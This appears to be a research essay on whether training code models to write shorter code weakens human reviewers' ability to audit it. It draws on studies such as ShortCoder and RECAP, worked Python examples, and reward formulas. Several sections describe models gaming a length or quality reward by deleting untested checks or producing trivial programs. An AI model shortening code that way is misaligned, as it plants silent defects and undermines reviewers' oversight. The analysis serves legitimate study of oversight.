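# Training code models to write shorter code, and how well human reviewers can audit the result

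## The question, and what counts as shorter code

A code model is a language model that writes or edits source code. Companies and research groups train it on large collections of programs and their documentation. Programmers use it to finish a half-written function, write a new one from a description or, when the model can run commands and open files, carry out a whole change to a project. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words, parts of words or symbols, and it produces its output one token at a time.

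Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using task-specific data to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A developer who wants shorter programs can fine-tune a model on pairs of long and short programs that do the same job, or let the model write many programs and reward it for the short ones that still pass their tests. Both methods are brevity training. The question is whether code from a model trained this way is harder for people to check.

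Developers have good reasons to want less code. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShortCoder* that every new token takes a complete pass through the model, which must also hold the preceding text in memory, so a longer program takes more computation and keeps the user waiting longer. Most commercial providers charge by the token. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, quote a price for OpenAI's GPT-4o of $10 per million output tokens, four times the input price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* later announced a verbosity setting with low, medium and high values, which lets developers shorten answers without training the model.

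Code length may also matter for maintenance, because somebody has to read a program again whenever it needs a change. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates that developers spend 30 to 70% of their working time understanding source code. If shorter code meant proportionally less to understand, brevity training would help the people who check code as well as those who pay for it.

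### Who reads the code

Most software teams require code review before a change to shared code becomes part of the product. The author submits a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code, usually as a "pull request" on a site such as GitHub. A colleague reads it, comments, may ask for revisions, and accepts or rejects it.

Models now write most of the code at some companies, and people no longer read all of it. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The team has moved most of the reading to machines. AI agents look for bugs in every pull request, a separate automated pass looks for security problems, and a classifier then sorts the change by risk to determine whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. Between June and September 2026,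 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by more than 40%. These figures come from the company's account of its own product, and the reversal rate leaves out defects that nobody noticed. Google describes a more traditional arrangement, in which AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

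*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, humans alone 10%, and both together 31%. Roughly 16% of the total therefore had a recorded human review. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, which suggests that they were not neglecting machine-written code in particular. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent ("fix this", "run the tests"), compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's work.

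People who do review code are short of time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30%. Review times also rose, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company, and lists the volume and size of pull requests among the causes of the extra burden on reviewers. A model that wrote less code could reduce that burden, depending on how it shortened the code.

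### Five kinds of shortening

A programmer or a model can make code smaller by removing layout, shortening names, folding several statements into one expression, replacing code with a call to something that already exists, or deleting material. These changes place quite different demands on a reader. The following Python function adds up the paid invoices in a list and stops with an error if an invoice has no status.

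```python
def total_paid(invoices: list) -> float:
    # Amounts are in euros.
    total = 0

    for invoice in invoices:
        status = invoice.get("status")

        if status is None:
            raise ValueError("no status")

        if status == "paid":
            total = total + invoice["amount"]

    return total
```

Each invoice is a dictionary, a collection of named fields. The call `invoice.get("status")` looks up the status field and returns the value `None` if the field is missing. The guard is the two lines starting at `if status is None`.

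**Removing layout** means deleting blank lines, spaces and indentation wherever the language permits. Python uses indentation to mark which statements belong together, so one space per level has to remain.

```python
def total_paid(invoices:list)->float:
 # Amounts are in euros.
 total=0
 for invoice in invoices:
  status=invoice.get("status")
  if status is None:raise ValueError("no status")
  if status=="paid":total=total+invoice["amount"]
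 return total
```

The computer runs exactly the same program. This is also the only kind of shortening that an automatic formatter can quickly undo by restoring the standard layout.

**Shortening names** replaces identifiers, the names a programmer chooses, with briefer ones. The function's own name stays here, because other code calls it.

```python
def total_paid(v: list) -> float:
    # Amounts are in euros.
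    t = 0

    for i in v:
        s = i.get("status")

        if s is None:
            raise ValueError("no status")

        if s == "paid":
            t = t + i["amount"]

    return t
```

The behaviour is again the same for any caller that passes the list by position. But no formatter can restore the name `status` from `s`, so a reader has to work out what `s` means from the line that sets it.

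**Folding statements** packs several steps into one expression.

```python
def total_paid(invoices: list) -> float:
    # Amounts are in euros.
    total = 0

    for invoice in invoices:
        if (status := invoice.get("status")) is None:
            raise ValueError("no status")

        total += invoice["amount"] if status == "paid" else 0

    return total
```

The `:=` operator stores the status and tests it in one expression, and the last line of the loop adds either the amount or zero. Liu and colleagues devised ten rewriting rules for the system they trained to write shorter code, and several make similar changes. One turns a four-line `if`/`else` into a one-line conditional expression, and another turns a loop into a list comprehension, Python's notation for building a list in a single expression.

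**Calling existing code** leaves the work to a function defined elsewhere. For example, the project may already have a helper, `require`, that returns a field's value and raises the same error when the field is missing.

```python
def total_paid(invoices: list) -> float:
    # Amounts are in euros.
    total = 0

    for invoice in invoices:
        status = require(invoice, "status")

        if status == "paid":
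            total = total + invoice["amount"]

    return total
```

A reader who knows `require` has less to check here. Anyone else must look it up or trust its name. Reviewers are more likely to face that choice with an obscure project helper than with a standard library function, which most of them have seen before.

**Deleting material** is the broadest kind. It covers comments (notes that the computer ignores), type annotations such as `: list` and `-> float` (which specify what sort of value a function takes and returns), dead code (which can never run), and checks. Removing the comment and the annotations from `total_paid` doesn't change its results, but nothing in the function then shows that the amounts are in euros. Removing the guard can change the results.

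```python
def total_paid(invoices: list) -> float:
    # Amounts are in euros.
    total = 0

    for invoice in invoices:
        status = invoice.get("status")

        if status == "paid":
            total = total + invoice["amount"]

    return total
```

Given three invoices (one of 100 euros marked paid, one of 80 marked unpaid, and one of 250 with no status), the original function stops and reports the problem. The version without the guard skips the third invoice because `None` does not equal `"paid"`, and returns 100. If the customer has paid the 250 euros, the correct total is 350. No error appears, and every test in which all the invoices have a status still passes.

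### The measures of length disagree

The table compares the seven versions. Character counts include spaces and line breaks. Token counts come from Python's own tokenizer, which splits source code into names, numbers, strings, operators and comments, and they exclude its tokens for line ends and indentation. The last column counts all the nodes in the abstract syntax tree that the `ast` module produces in Python 3.9 or later. Python builds this tree from a program after discarding layout and comments, and every statement, name, value and operator has at least one node in it.

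| Version | Characters | Python tokens | Lines | Syntax-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 315 | 52 | 14 | 58 |
| Layout removed | 242 | 52 | 8 | 58 |
| Names shortened | 252 | 52 | 14 | 58 |
| Statements folded | 289 | 52 | 11 | 54 |
| Existing helper called | 250 | 42 | 11 | 47 |
| Comment and annotations deleted | 272 | 47 | 13 | 54 |
| Guard deleted | 245 | 42 | 11 | 47 |

Removing the layout saves 23% of the characters, more than any other treatment, but no syntax-tree nodes. Shortening the names saves a fifth of the characters and doesn't change the other three measures. Folding removes three lines but leaves the number of Python tokens unchanged, because the new operators and brackets replace the old ones one for one.

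In the table, the version that calls the helper and the version that drops the guard have the same number of tokens, lines and nodes, and differ by five characters. The helper version does everything the original did, but the version without the guard can silently return the wrong total. A training reward based on length would score the two equally, or the faulty one slightly higher if it counted characters, unless a test included an invoice with no status.

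A language model's tokenizer would give different counts in the token column. It splits text without regard for Python's grammar, so layout adds tokens, and a long name can take several. A typical tokenizer splits `parse_user_input` into three tokens, in an example from Liu and colleagues. A common word such as `total` is often a single token already, so shortening it to `t` may not reduce the count. Pan and colleagues removed layout from 100,000 source files in each of several languages, only where this left the syntax tree unchanged, and counted tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The count fell by 14.7% for Java and 13.2% for both C++ and C#, but by 4.0% for Python, where much of the layout is compulsory. In one small Java class it fell from 60 tokens to 47. Different models' tokenizers also give different counts for the same text, so a claim that a method "cuts code by 20%" is hard to interpret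 without knowing what its author counted and which kind of shortening produced the reduction.

Shortening code is different from making a smaller patch. Patch size is the amount of existing code that a change touches, and a change that shortens the code can still be a large patch. Renaming the variables in `total_paid` shortens the function but modifies eight lines out of fourteen. Removing the guard deletes three lines, one of them blank. Patch size also matters for review. In *Position*, which urges researchers to build coding agents around the people who use them, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' patches with the human-written reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The agents' patches were consistently longer, even when the agents succeeded at a high rate. An agent that learned to leave unrelated code alone would save its reviewers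 some work without making any line denser.

### Readability, comprehension and audit

People who say short code is "easier to read" may mean any of several things, which researchers measure in different ways.

Readability is a judgement about how easy code is to understand, which researchers usually collect as a rating, for example from 1 to 5. Sergeyuk and colleagues had 390 programmers assess 120 short Java programs that ChatGPT had written, and found that the programmers often considered the concise ones that ran properly to be readable. This favours brevity, though the raters agreed with each other only weakly. The ratings are also only opinions, and a programmer can find a function pleasant to read and be wrong about what it does. The version of `total_paid` without its guard, for example, is arguably the most pleasant of the seven to read.

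Comprehension is working out what the code does. Experimenters can test it by asking participants to predict a program's output, answer questions about the program or locate a defect. Wyrich and colleagues, who mapped 95 such experiments from 1979 to 2019, note evidence that readability and comprehensibility do not necessarily correlate. They also found that experimenters rarely define comprehension before measuring it, so in practice each study defines it by the task it uses.

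An audit is reading with a decision at the end. The reviewer has to judge whether the code is correct, safe and what somebody asked for, and so whether to accept it. This requires comprehension and more besides, since a reader can understand perfectly well that a function skips invoices with no status and still not realise that the accounting department needs to hear about them. Wang and colleagues offer a definition of verifiability that comes close to what an audit needs:

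V = E[A(s, y*)]

Here s is the person's verdict on an output, y* is the correct verdict, A measures how well the two agree, and E is the average over many outputs. By this definition, code is verifiable to the extent that people who check it reach the correct verdict.

For this question, the rate of missed defects, meaning the share of defective code that reviewers accept, is a better measure than average agreement with the truth. Suppose that ten of 100 patches contain a defect. A reviewer who accepts all of them without looking is right 90 times but misses all ten defects. A careful reviewer who rejects eight of the defective patches and, by mistake, four good ones is right 94 times and misses only two defects. Reviewers' confidence can't replace this measure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored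 by a vendor of AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and the survey does not show whether that 26% catch more defects.

Time and accuracy also need to be separated. Many reading experiments record how long participants take. Wyrich and colleagues give the example of a study by Hofmeister and colleagues, in which professional C# developers looked for defects in short pieces of code whose identifiers were full words, abbreviations or single letters. The study measured how long participants took to find the defect successfully, and they were fastest with full words. A team can use this result to estimate how much time short names add, but it is much weaker evidence of how many defects reviewers would miss, because the measure only covers cases in which somebody found the defect. A slower reader who keeps going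 may miss nothing. Slowness leads to missed defects when the reader stops early, which is more likely when a reviewer has many pull requests waiting.

### The argument to test

The direct way to settle the matter would be an experiment. Take a code model, give a copy of it brevity training, have both write solutions to the same tasks, and count the defects that human reviewers miss in each set. No published study appears to have done this. The worry about brevity training rests instead on a chain of inference:

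1. Brevity training leads code models to produce kinds of shortening that burden readers.
2. In experiments, those kinds of shortening slow readers down or mislead them.
3. Whatever slows or misleads the subjects of these experiments makes auditors miss more defects.
4. Nothing else about shorter code offsets that loss.

Therefore, brevity training reduces human oversight of code.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold for the same kind of shortening. Suppose a paper reports that a model uses 20% fewer tokens because it writes list comprehensions. An experiment on single-letter names doesn't show whether that model's code has become harder to check. A single system can also mix kinds of shortening. The rules of Liu and colleagues include one that deletes needless parentheses, one that folds an `if`/`else` into an expression, and one that replaces a hand-written lookup with Python's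 `get` method. There is no reason to expect these to affect a reader in the same way.

Premise 1 also assumes that the reviewer sees the short form, which may not be the case. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the layout from code before it goes to a model and restores the layout afterwards, in an average of 76 milliseconds per sample. *Token Sugar* (2025) describes a shorthand for models that a program can expand back into ordinary code. A developer who uses such a tool pays for fewer tokens, and the reviewer still reads normal Python.

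The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct support. Experimental subjects typically answer a single question about a short, unfamiliar piece of code, whereas an auditor may know the project, run the tests or ask the author what a line is for, and may also be tired and in a hurry. The link from reading to missed defects is more plausible when shortening misleads reviewers than when it only slows them down, because a reviewer who has misread a line has no reason to look at it again, while one who finds a line difficult is at least aware of the difficulty.

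Deleted checks don't fit the chain well. A function without its guard is no harder to read, and it might well score higher than the original on a comprehension test. But the shorter code is wrong, and to catch the error the reviewer would have to notice that the check is missing. So brevity training could harm oversight even if premise 2 is false, by adding defects that careful reading does not easily expose.

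For premise 4, the most obvious possible offset is that reviewers have less to read. A reviewer with twenty minutes can spend twice as long on each line of a 100-line change as on each line of a 200-line change. Whether this outweighs the extra difficulty of denser lines depends on how much denser they are. A second possible offset is that people might review some code that nobody reads now. Duma and colleagues found no trace of a human reviewer on 84% of agents' pull requests. If shorter changes led people to review some of these, they could catch more defects in total even while missing a larger share of the defects in the code they read.

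## What brevity training does to a model's code

The argument's first premise is that brevity training makes models shorten code in ways that burden readers, but some shortening clearly doesn't. If a model pads its code, training may remove material that reviewers don't want, so the code's length before training matters.

### Model-written code before brevity training

Coding agents usually change more lines than a developer does to fix the same problem. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined 28 systems from the November 2025 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. For every problem a system solved, they divided the size of its patch by the size of the developer's patch, then averaged the ratios. The median system added and deleted 121.78% more lines than the developers. The median excess in cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through code,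 was 43.99%. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, though six added less complexity.

These percentages exaggerate the amount of extra text. A five-line patch for a problem that a developer fixed in one line counts as 400% longer, so a few tiny fixes can greatly raise a system's average. Some systems also leave test files or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches. The most extreme system, built on the model GLM 4.6, averaged 15,143% more changed lines and left such files in its patches for 320 of the 341 problems it solved. But the median system left them in only seven, so stray files don't explain the typical excess.

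Drawing on earlier research, Luo and colleagues listed the ways patches become inflated. These include comments that explain the fix, new helper functions that duplicate existing ones, edits to unrelated code, rewrites of whole functions, separate checks for individual edge cases, and cosmetic changes such as reordered imports. A reviewer could do without most of these. Prompting for smaller patches does not seem to help much. Systems explicitly told to write minimal patches produced patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. The excess was 406% for systems that revised their patches repeatedly and 96% for those that didn't. These are only associations, since the systems differ in many other respects, but they suggest why somebody might turn from prompting to training.

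The excess also grows as agents build on their own work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories, and in most runs it became more verbose with each extension. Instructions about quality made the initial code less verbose but did not slow the growth.

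Two findings suggest the opposite. Kadam quotes a comparison in which models' code tended to be "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-CI* that all 20 models they tested changed fewer lines than the human developers had.

The design of SWE-CI probably explains most of the contradiction. Each of its 100 tasks gives agents an old version of a Python project and up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a later version. The developers had taken an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) to produce the later version, and had changed at least 500 lines of source code. That count includes all their work in the period, even work that no test depended on. The agents only had to pass the tests, and were told to make only necessary changes. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, compares two fixes for the same reported problem,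 which is closer to what a reviewer sees in a pull request.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' extra lines went into better structure. They report that all 20 models did worse than the developers on a maintainability index, which draws on measures such as cyclomatic complexity, although 15 did better than the developers on surface conventions such as line length and naming. Both explanations may be partly right. A small change is not necessarily simple, and training a model only to write fewer lines could move it towards the pattern that SWE-CI found.

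### ShortCoder: learning from rewritten programs

ShortCoder is a direct example of brevity training by imitation. Liu and colleagues read through MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and wrote six rules for shortening the solutions. Three Python experts added four more from the language's documentation. The researchers applied the rules to existing solutions, singly and in combination, to produce 596 pairs of long and short programs. Some rules had no solutions to apply to because, for instance, MBPP exercises rarely open files. For these rules, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate new problems with both long and short solutions, which brought the total to 828 pairs.

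The researchers used the pairs to fine-tune CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, for five passes through the data. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so a single graphics processor was enough. After training, a user only had to describe the problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests, the average output fell 18.1%, from 197.80 tokens to 162.02, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 47.4% to 61.2%.

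A change of style alone seems unlikely to increase the number of correct answers. MBPP and HumanEval contain similar exercises, so the model may have benefited from practice. A second copy of CodeLlama trained on the long versions of the same programs would have been a useful control. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of either improvement came from the short versions.

The token counts are also difficult to interpret. In a separate comparison with prompting, the reported number of generated tokens exceeds the number of input tokens by 34 to 62 for every method, even though the inputs range from 114 to 853 tokens. The generated count may therefore include the prompt. If so, ShortCoder wrote about 48 tokens of new code per problem, while prompting with a list of the rules produced about 34. Fine-tuning would still use fewer tokens in total because it needs no long prompt, but it would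 not have produced the shortest code.

The rules themselves are mostly of the folding kind:

| Rewriting rule | Kind of shortening |
|---|---|
| Separate assignments of one value become `a = b = c = 1` | Folding statements |
| `x = x + y` becomes `x += y` | Folding statements |
| A four-line `if`/`else` becomes a conditional expression | Folding statements |
| A loop becomes a list or dictionary comprehension | Folding statements |
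| Separate `del` statements become `del a, b, c` | Folding statements |
| `return (x + y)` becomes `return x + y` | Removing layout |
| An `if` nested under `else` becomes `elif` | Removing layout |
| A test for a key, with a fallback, becomes `d.get(key, default)` | Calling existing code |
| Joining strings with `+` becomes `str.format()` | Calling existing code |
| `open()` and `close()` become `with open()` | Calling existing code |

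Two rules are listed under layout because they leave Python's syntax tree unchanged. The other eight alter it, although Liu and colleagues describe all ten as derived from transformations that preserve the tree. No rule shortens a name or deletes a comment, a type annotation or an explicit check. Some rules probably help readers. Using `elif` removes a level of nesting, and `with open()` closes the file even if an error interrupts the program.

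At least three of the rules can change what a program does. The chained assignment is safe for numbers, but with a list it gives two names to one object:

```python
a = []
b = []
a.append(1)
print(b)        # []

a = b = []
a.append(1)
print(b)        # [1]
```

The `+=` rule has a similar problem. For a list, `x = x + y` builds a new list, whereas `x += y` extends the existing one, which other parts of the program may be using:

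```python
def with_fee(prices):
    prices = prices + [5]
    return prices

def with_fee_short(prices):
    prices += [5]
    return prices

cart = [20, 30]
with_fee(cart)
print(cart)     # [20, 30]
with_fee_short(cart)
print(cart)     # [20, 30, 5]
```

Anyone who calls the short function twice charges the customer's cart two fees. The third case concerns `get`. An `if`/`else` computes the fallback value only when the key is missing, but Python evaluates the arguments of a call before making it, so `get` computes the fallback every time:

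```python
def ask_server():
    print("contacting server")
    return 0

rates = {"EUR": 1.0}

if "EUR" in rates:
    rate = rates["EUR"]
else:
    rate = ask_server()                  # does not run

rate = rates.get("EUR", ask_server())    # prints "contacting server"
```

Both versions set `rate` to 1.0, so both would pass a test of the result. The short version also contacts the server, which could be slow, or harmful if the call changed something.

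The training pairs may contain none of these errors, since the researchers checked that the two versions of each program were consistent. The higher pass rate on HumanEval also gives no sign that the tuned model makes them often. But a model that has learned to prefer `+=` may use it where the difference matters, and a reviewer has little reason to question such an ordinary line.

Liu and colleagues had four volunteers, each with more than three years of software development experience, score the tuned model's code for 50 HumanEval problems on comprehensibility, clarity and relevance to the problem. For comparison, the volunteers also scored code from an untuned model given three different prompts.

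| Method | Comprehensibility | Clarity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for short code | 2.66 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Prompt listing the rules | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Prompt with rules and examples | 2.44 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| ShortCoder | 2.70 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

ShortCoder tied with the rule-listing prompt on comprehensibility, trailed it by 0.01 on clarity, and led only on relevance, which penalises superfluous material and so partly rewards brevity. These scores do not support the paper's conclusion that ShortCoder "significantly outperformed the baselines across all three criteria", and the paper reports no significance test.

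The lack of an ordinary baseline limits the study more than the near-ties do. All four methods aimed at short code, so the volunteers never scored what CodeLlama writes when it isn't asked for brevity. The result shows that fine-tuning produced code about as pleasant to read as the best of the prompts did, but not whether either kind was harder to read than ordinary output. The volunteers also only rated the code and did not look for defects.

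### RECAP: learning to trim patches

Luo and colleagues trained a model to shorten patches written by another system. Their tool, RECAP, takes a problem description, the relevant code and a candidate patch, and returns a smaller patch. It is built around Qwen-3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

The training data consisted of 5,540 examples from three sources. Of these, 1,227 paired two correct solutions to an exercise, and the target was the one that kept more of the original code. Another 533 paired a commit containing a bug fix and unrelated work with the fix alone. The remaining 3,780 came from concise patches by developers. GPT-5.2 either inflated these patches using the bad habits listed above or wrote large patches for the same problems from scratch, and the model being trained had to recover the developer's version. In 328 of these examples, the patch was already concise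 and the correct answer was to leave it unchanged.

Training had two phases. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the short patch along with a written explanation of the changes. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the better one. In each pair, the better answer was the developer's patch, and the worse one was a larger patch the model had written after the first phase.

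The researchers then applied RECAP to the patches of four existing systems on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many problems each system solved and by how much its patches exceeded the developers' patches in lines changed.

| System | Solved originally | Solved after phase one | Solved after both | Excess lines originally | Excess lines after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
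| Agentless | 254 | 255 | 258 | +17.62% | −9.94% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 273 | 357 | +690.91% | +24.69% |
| Moatless | 354 | 280 | 350 | +133.44% | +5.09% |
| OpenHands | 359 | 295 | 363 | +126.60% | −2.89% |

Supervised training alone, in which the model learned to imitate short patches, did serious damage. On average the four systems solved 325 problems with their original patches, 276 after this first phase and 332 after both phases. Luo and colleagues say that the first phase taught the model to cut too much and the second taught it to hold back. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. Patches were shorter on average after both phases (4.24% longer than the developers') than after the first alone (15.21% longer), and the second phase used overly long patches as its rejected answers, which seems unlikely to teach a model to cut less. The second phase may instead have made the model better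 at telling which lines a fix needs.

The totals also hide many changes in both directions. Across the four systems, RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed and broke 93 that had worked, about 7% of the 1,300 working patches it received. Luo and colleagues offer a setting that runs the tests and keeps the original patch if the shorter one fails. This setting broke nothing in their evaluation because it used the benchmark's own tests. A team with weaker tests would have to read the patches to find the broken ones its tests missed.

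RECAP shortens code by a different mix of methods from ShortCoder. It drops unrelated edits from the patch, deletes material, and replaces duplicated logic. In one published example it removes a redundant branch, and in another it turns four nearly identical `if` blocks into a loop. Most of this should make a reviewer's job easier. But the list of excess that guided the inflation also includes explanatory comments and case-by-case checks, and a model trained to remove these could remove a useful one.

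The complexity scores can't show whether it does. On average, the original patches added 56% more cyclomatic complexity than the developers' patches, and the trimmed ones added 16% less. A lower score will often mean simpler code, but deleting the guard from `total_paid`, the invoice function in the previous section, also lowers its complexity, from 4 to 3. No person reviewed RECAP's patches in the study, and Luo and colleagues call their measures of size and complexity "proxies for review effort".

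### Rewarding short programs

A developer can also reward a model for length directly and let it find its own ways to save space. An early formula appears in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*. They did not fine-tune a model for brevity. Their system searched through possible programs token by token, asked a model to complete the promising beginnings, ran the results on tests and used the scores to decide where to search next. To get shorter programs, they changed the score to

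R = p + 0.1 · exp(−l / 20)

where p is the share of tests passed and l is the number of characters in the program. The average length fell from 248 characters to 191, and the pass rate slipped from 23.14% to 22.82%. In one example, the search replaced a program of 187 characters with one of 78 that still passed every test. The longer program began with a comment and contained the same loop twice, so a reviewer would have lost little.

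The same formula could serve as a reward in fine-tuning, where it would reward each removed character more in shorter programs. Removing one character multiplies the length bonus by exp(1/20), or about 1.051, whatever the program's length. Because shorter programs have a larger bonus, the same 5% increase adds more to it.

| Length in characters | Length bonus | Gain from removing one more character |
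|---|---|---|
| 187 | 0.0000087 | 0.00000045 |
| 78 | 0.0020 | 0.00010 |
| 40 | 0.0135 | 0.00069 |

Removing one more character raises the reward about 1,550 times as much when a program is 40 characters long as when it is 187. The model therefore has almost no incentive to tidy a long, padded program and a much stronger one to shorten a program that is already short. By that point, comments and repetition have probably gone, and the characters left to remove are in names, spaces and checks. A fixed penalty per character would give the same incentive at every length, and a bonus that stopped growing below some reasonable length would remove the incentive to cut further.

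The tests provide some protection. The length bonus can't exceed 0.1, so with ten tests or fewer, shortening a program can't make up for a failed test. With 100 tests, a failure lowers the score by only 0.01, while cutting a program from 78 characters to 40 adds 0.0115. A program that made that cut by dropping a necessary check, and failed one test as a result, would score higher than the correct one. If no test covers the check, removing it doesn't lower the score.

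Even a very small bonus for brevity may affect training. Many reinforcement-learning methods sample several programs for the same problem and compare their rewards, often after dividing by the spread within the group. When every program in the group passes all the tests, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division can magnify a small difference.

The unit used to measure length also influences what a model learns to remove. By the earlier counts for `total_paid`, if length is measured in characters, stripping the layout, shortening the names and deleting the guard would each earn about the same reward. If it is measured in syntax tree nodes, changing the layout or names would earn nothing, but deleting the guard or calling a helper would still be rewarded. Measuring it in a language model's tokens would give results somewhere between the two.

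Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to encourage comments. A bonus for each comment would have led the search to repeat meaningless ones, so they capped the count at five and kept the length penalty. Even so, none of the comments in their published example explains the program, which adds two numbers. The comments are a line naming the Python interpreter, a declaration of the text encoding and a remark about Python versions. Kadam found the same weakness across the research on code quality. Models learn to satisfy a single automatic measure without improving the code, and in some cases reinforcement learning produced trivial programs. Few studies could detect such a side effect, since only 70 of the 628 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

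Models can also become more concise without a length reward. In *TAROT*, Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to nine billion parameters and rewarded them only for passing tests. The stronger models' answers got shorter during training. Shorter average answers went with higher benchmark scores, and average answer length predicted those scores better than the training reward did. This correlation doesn't show that forcing a model to be brief would make it more capable, and the answers may have included explanations as well as code. To isolate the effect of a length reward, researchers should compare the model with one that had the same training without that reward, not only with the model before training.

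### Code golf as the extreme case

Code golf is a pastime in which programmers solve a problem in as few characters as they can. It shows where a reward for length leads when nothing else counts except passing the tests. A golfed version of `total_paid` might look like this:

```python
total_paid=lambda v:sum(i["amount"]for i in v if i["status"]=="paid")
```

This version is 69 characters long, compared with 315 for the original, and combines all five kinds of shortening. It removes the layout, shortens `invoices` to `v`, replaces the loop with a single expression, uses the built-in function `sum` to add, and omits the comment, the type annotations and the guard. An experienced Python programmer can still read it without much trouble.

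The change in the golfed version's behaviour is harder to see. If an invoice has no status field, the program still stops with an error, because `i["status"]` fails when the field is missing. But if the field holds `None`, as it might when the incoming data has an empty value, the original stops with an error and the golfed version silently skips the invoice. A reviewer who remembered that missing statuses should cause an error could test an invoice with no status field, see the error and wrongly conclude that the check was still there.

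In *CodeGolf Bench*, Padwal (2025) asked nine models to solve 115 problems with the shortest Python and C++ programs they could write, and compared the results with people's solutions on code.golf. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an average percentile of 70.97, counting its best attempt at each problem and scoring failures as zero. No model passed the tests on more than 43.5% of its first attempts in either language. Padwal did not run the same problems without the demand for brevity, so it isn't clear how many failures came from that demand. The models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Padwal did not measure how well people could read the best-scoring programs, and leaves the relation between brevity and readability to future work.

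### Which objectives produce which kinds of shortening

The evidence for the first premise varies with the training objective. Much of it comes from the training data or the reward formula, because the studies seldom categorize the shortened output.

| Objective | Shortening it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating programs rewritten by ShortCoder's rules | Folded statements and calls to existing code | The ten rules; no count of how often the tuned model uses each |
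| Trimming patches, as in RECAP | Fewer unrelated edits and less duplicated logic, but also deleted comments and checks | The training examples and measured patch sizes |
| Rewarding fewer characters | Stripped layout, short names, deleted comments and untested checks | The reward formula, with code golf as the limit |
| Rewarding fewer syntax-tree nodes | Calls to existing code, deleted annotations and untested checks, some folding | Counts for the versions of `total_paid` |

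Brevity training can produce code that is burdensome to review, but a developer who chooses the examples or the unit of length has considerable control over what kind of code results. The most persistent danger is that the model will drop checks that no test covers, because removing one shortens a program by every measure in the table. The effect on names depends on the objective. Experiments on single-letter identifiers are directly relevant to a model rewarded for saving characters, but barely relevant to ShortCoder, whose rules don't change any names.

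## Shorter names, and fewer comments and type annotations

The argument's second premise is that the kinds of shortening a model learns slow readers down or mislead them. Experimenters can test this by changing names, comments and type annotations. These changes normally leave a program's behaviour the same, so any difference in readers' performance can be attributed to the text.

### Two predictions about short names

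Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt's *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code* gives psychological reasons why shorter names could make code easier or harder to understand. Working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for more short items than long ones, so a reader keeping track of `t`, `i` and `s` might have more capacity left for the logic. But a familiar word calls up a concept from long-term memory, which lets the reader treat several details as one unit. For example, a reader can guess that `status` holds a value such as "paid" or "unpaid", but can guess almost nothing from `s`.

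Names may also affect how a reader interprets the rest of the code. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites a theory by Brooks that readers use names to form a hypothesis about what the code does. This saves work when the name is accurate, but an inaccurate name gives the reader a wrong idea that they may never correct.

### Letters, abbreviations and full words

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, showed programmers twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines, without comments. Each function had three versions, in which the same variable might be named `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or just the initials `pn`. Participants read a function for a minute or two, then described its purpose on a new screen and rated their confidence. Altogether 128 people answered at least one question, and 80 finished all twelve.

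Two of the researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 5, where 3 meant half right and 4 mostly correct. The average was 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for initials. The difference between words and abbreviations was not statistically significant, but initials were clearly worse than both. The results of a later memory test also contradicted the first prediction. Participants recognised 81% of the words and abbreviations that had appeared in the code, but only 72% of the initials.

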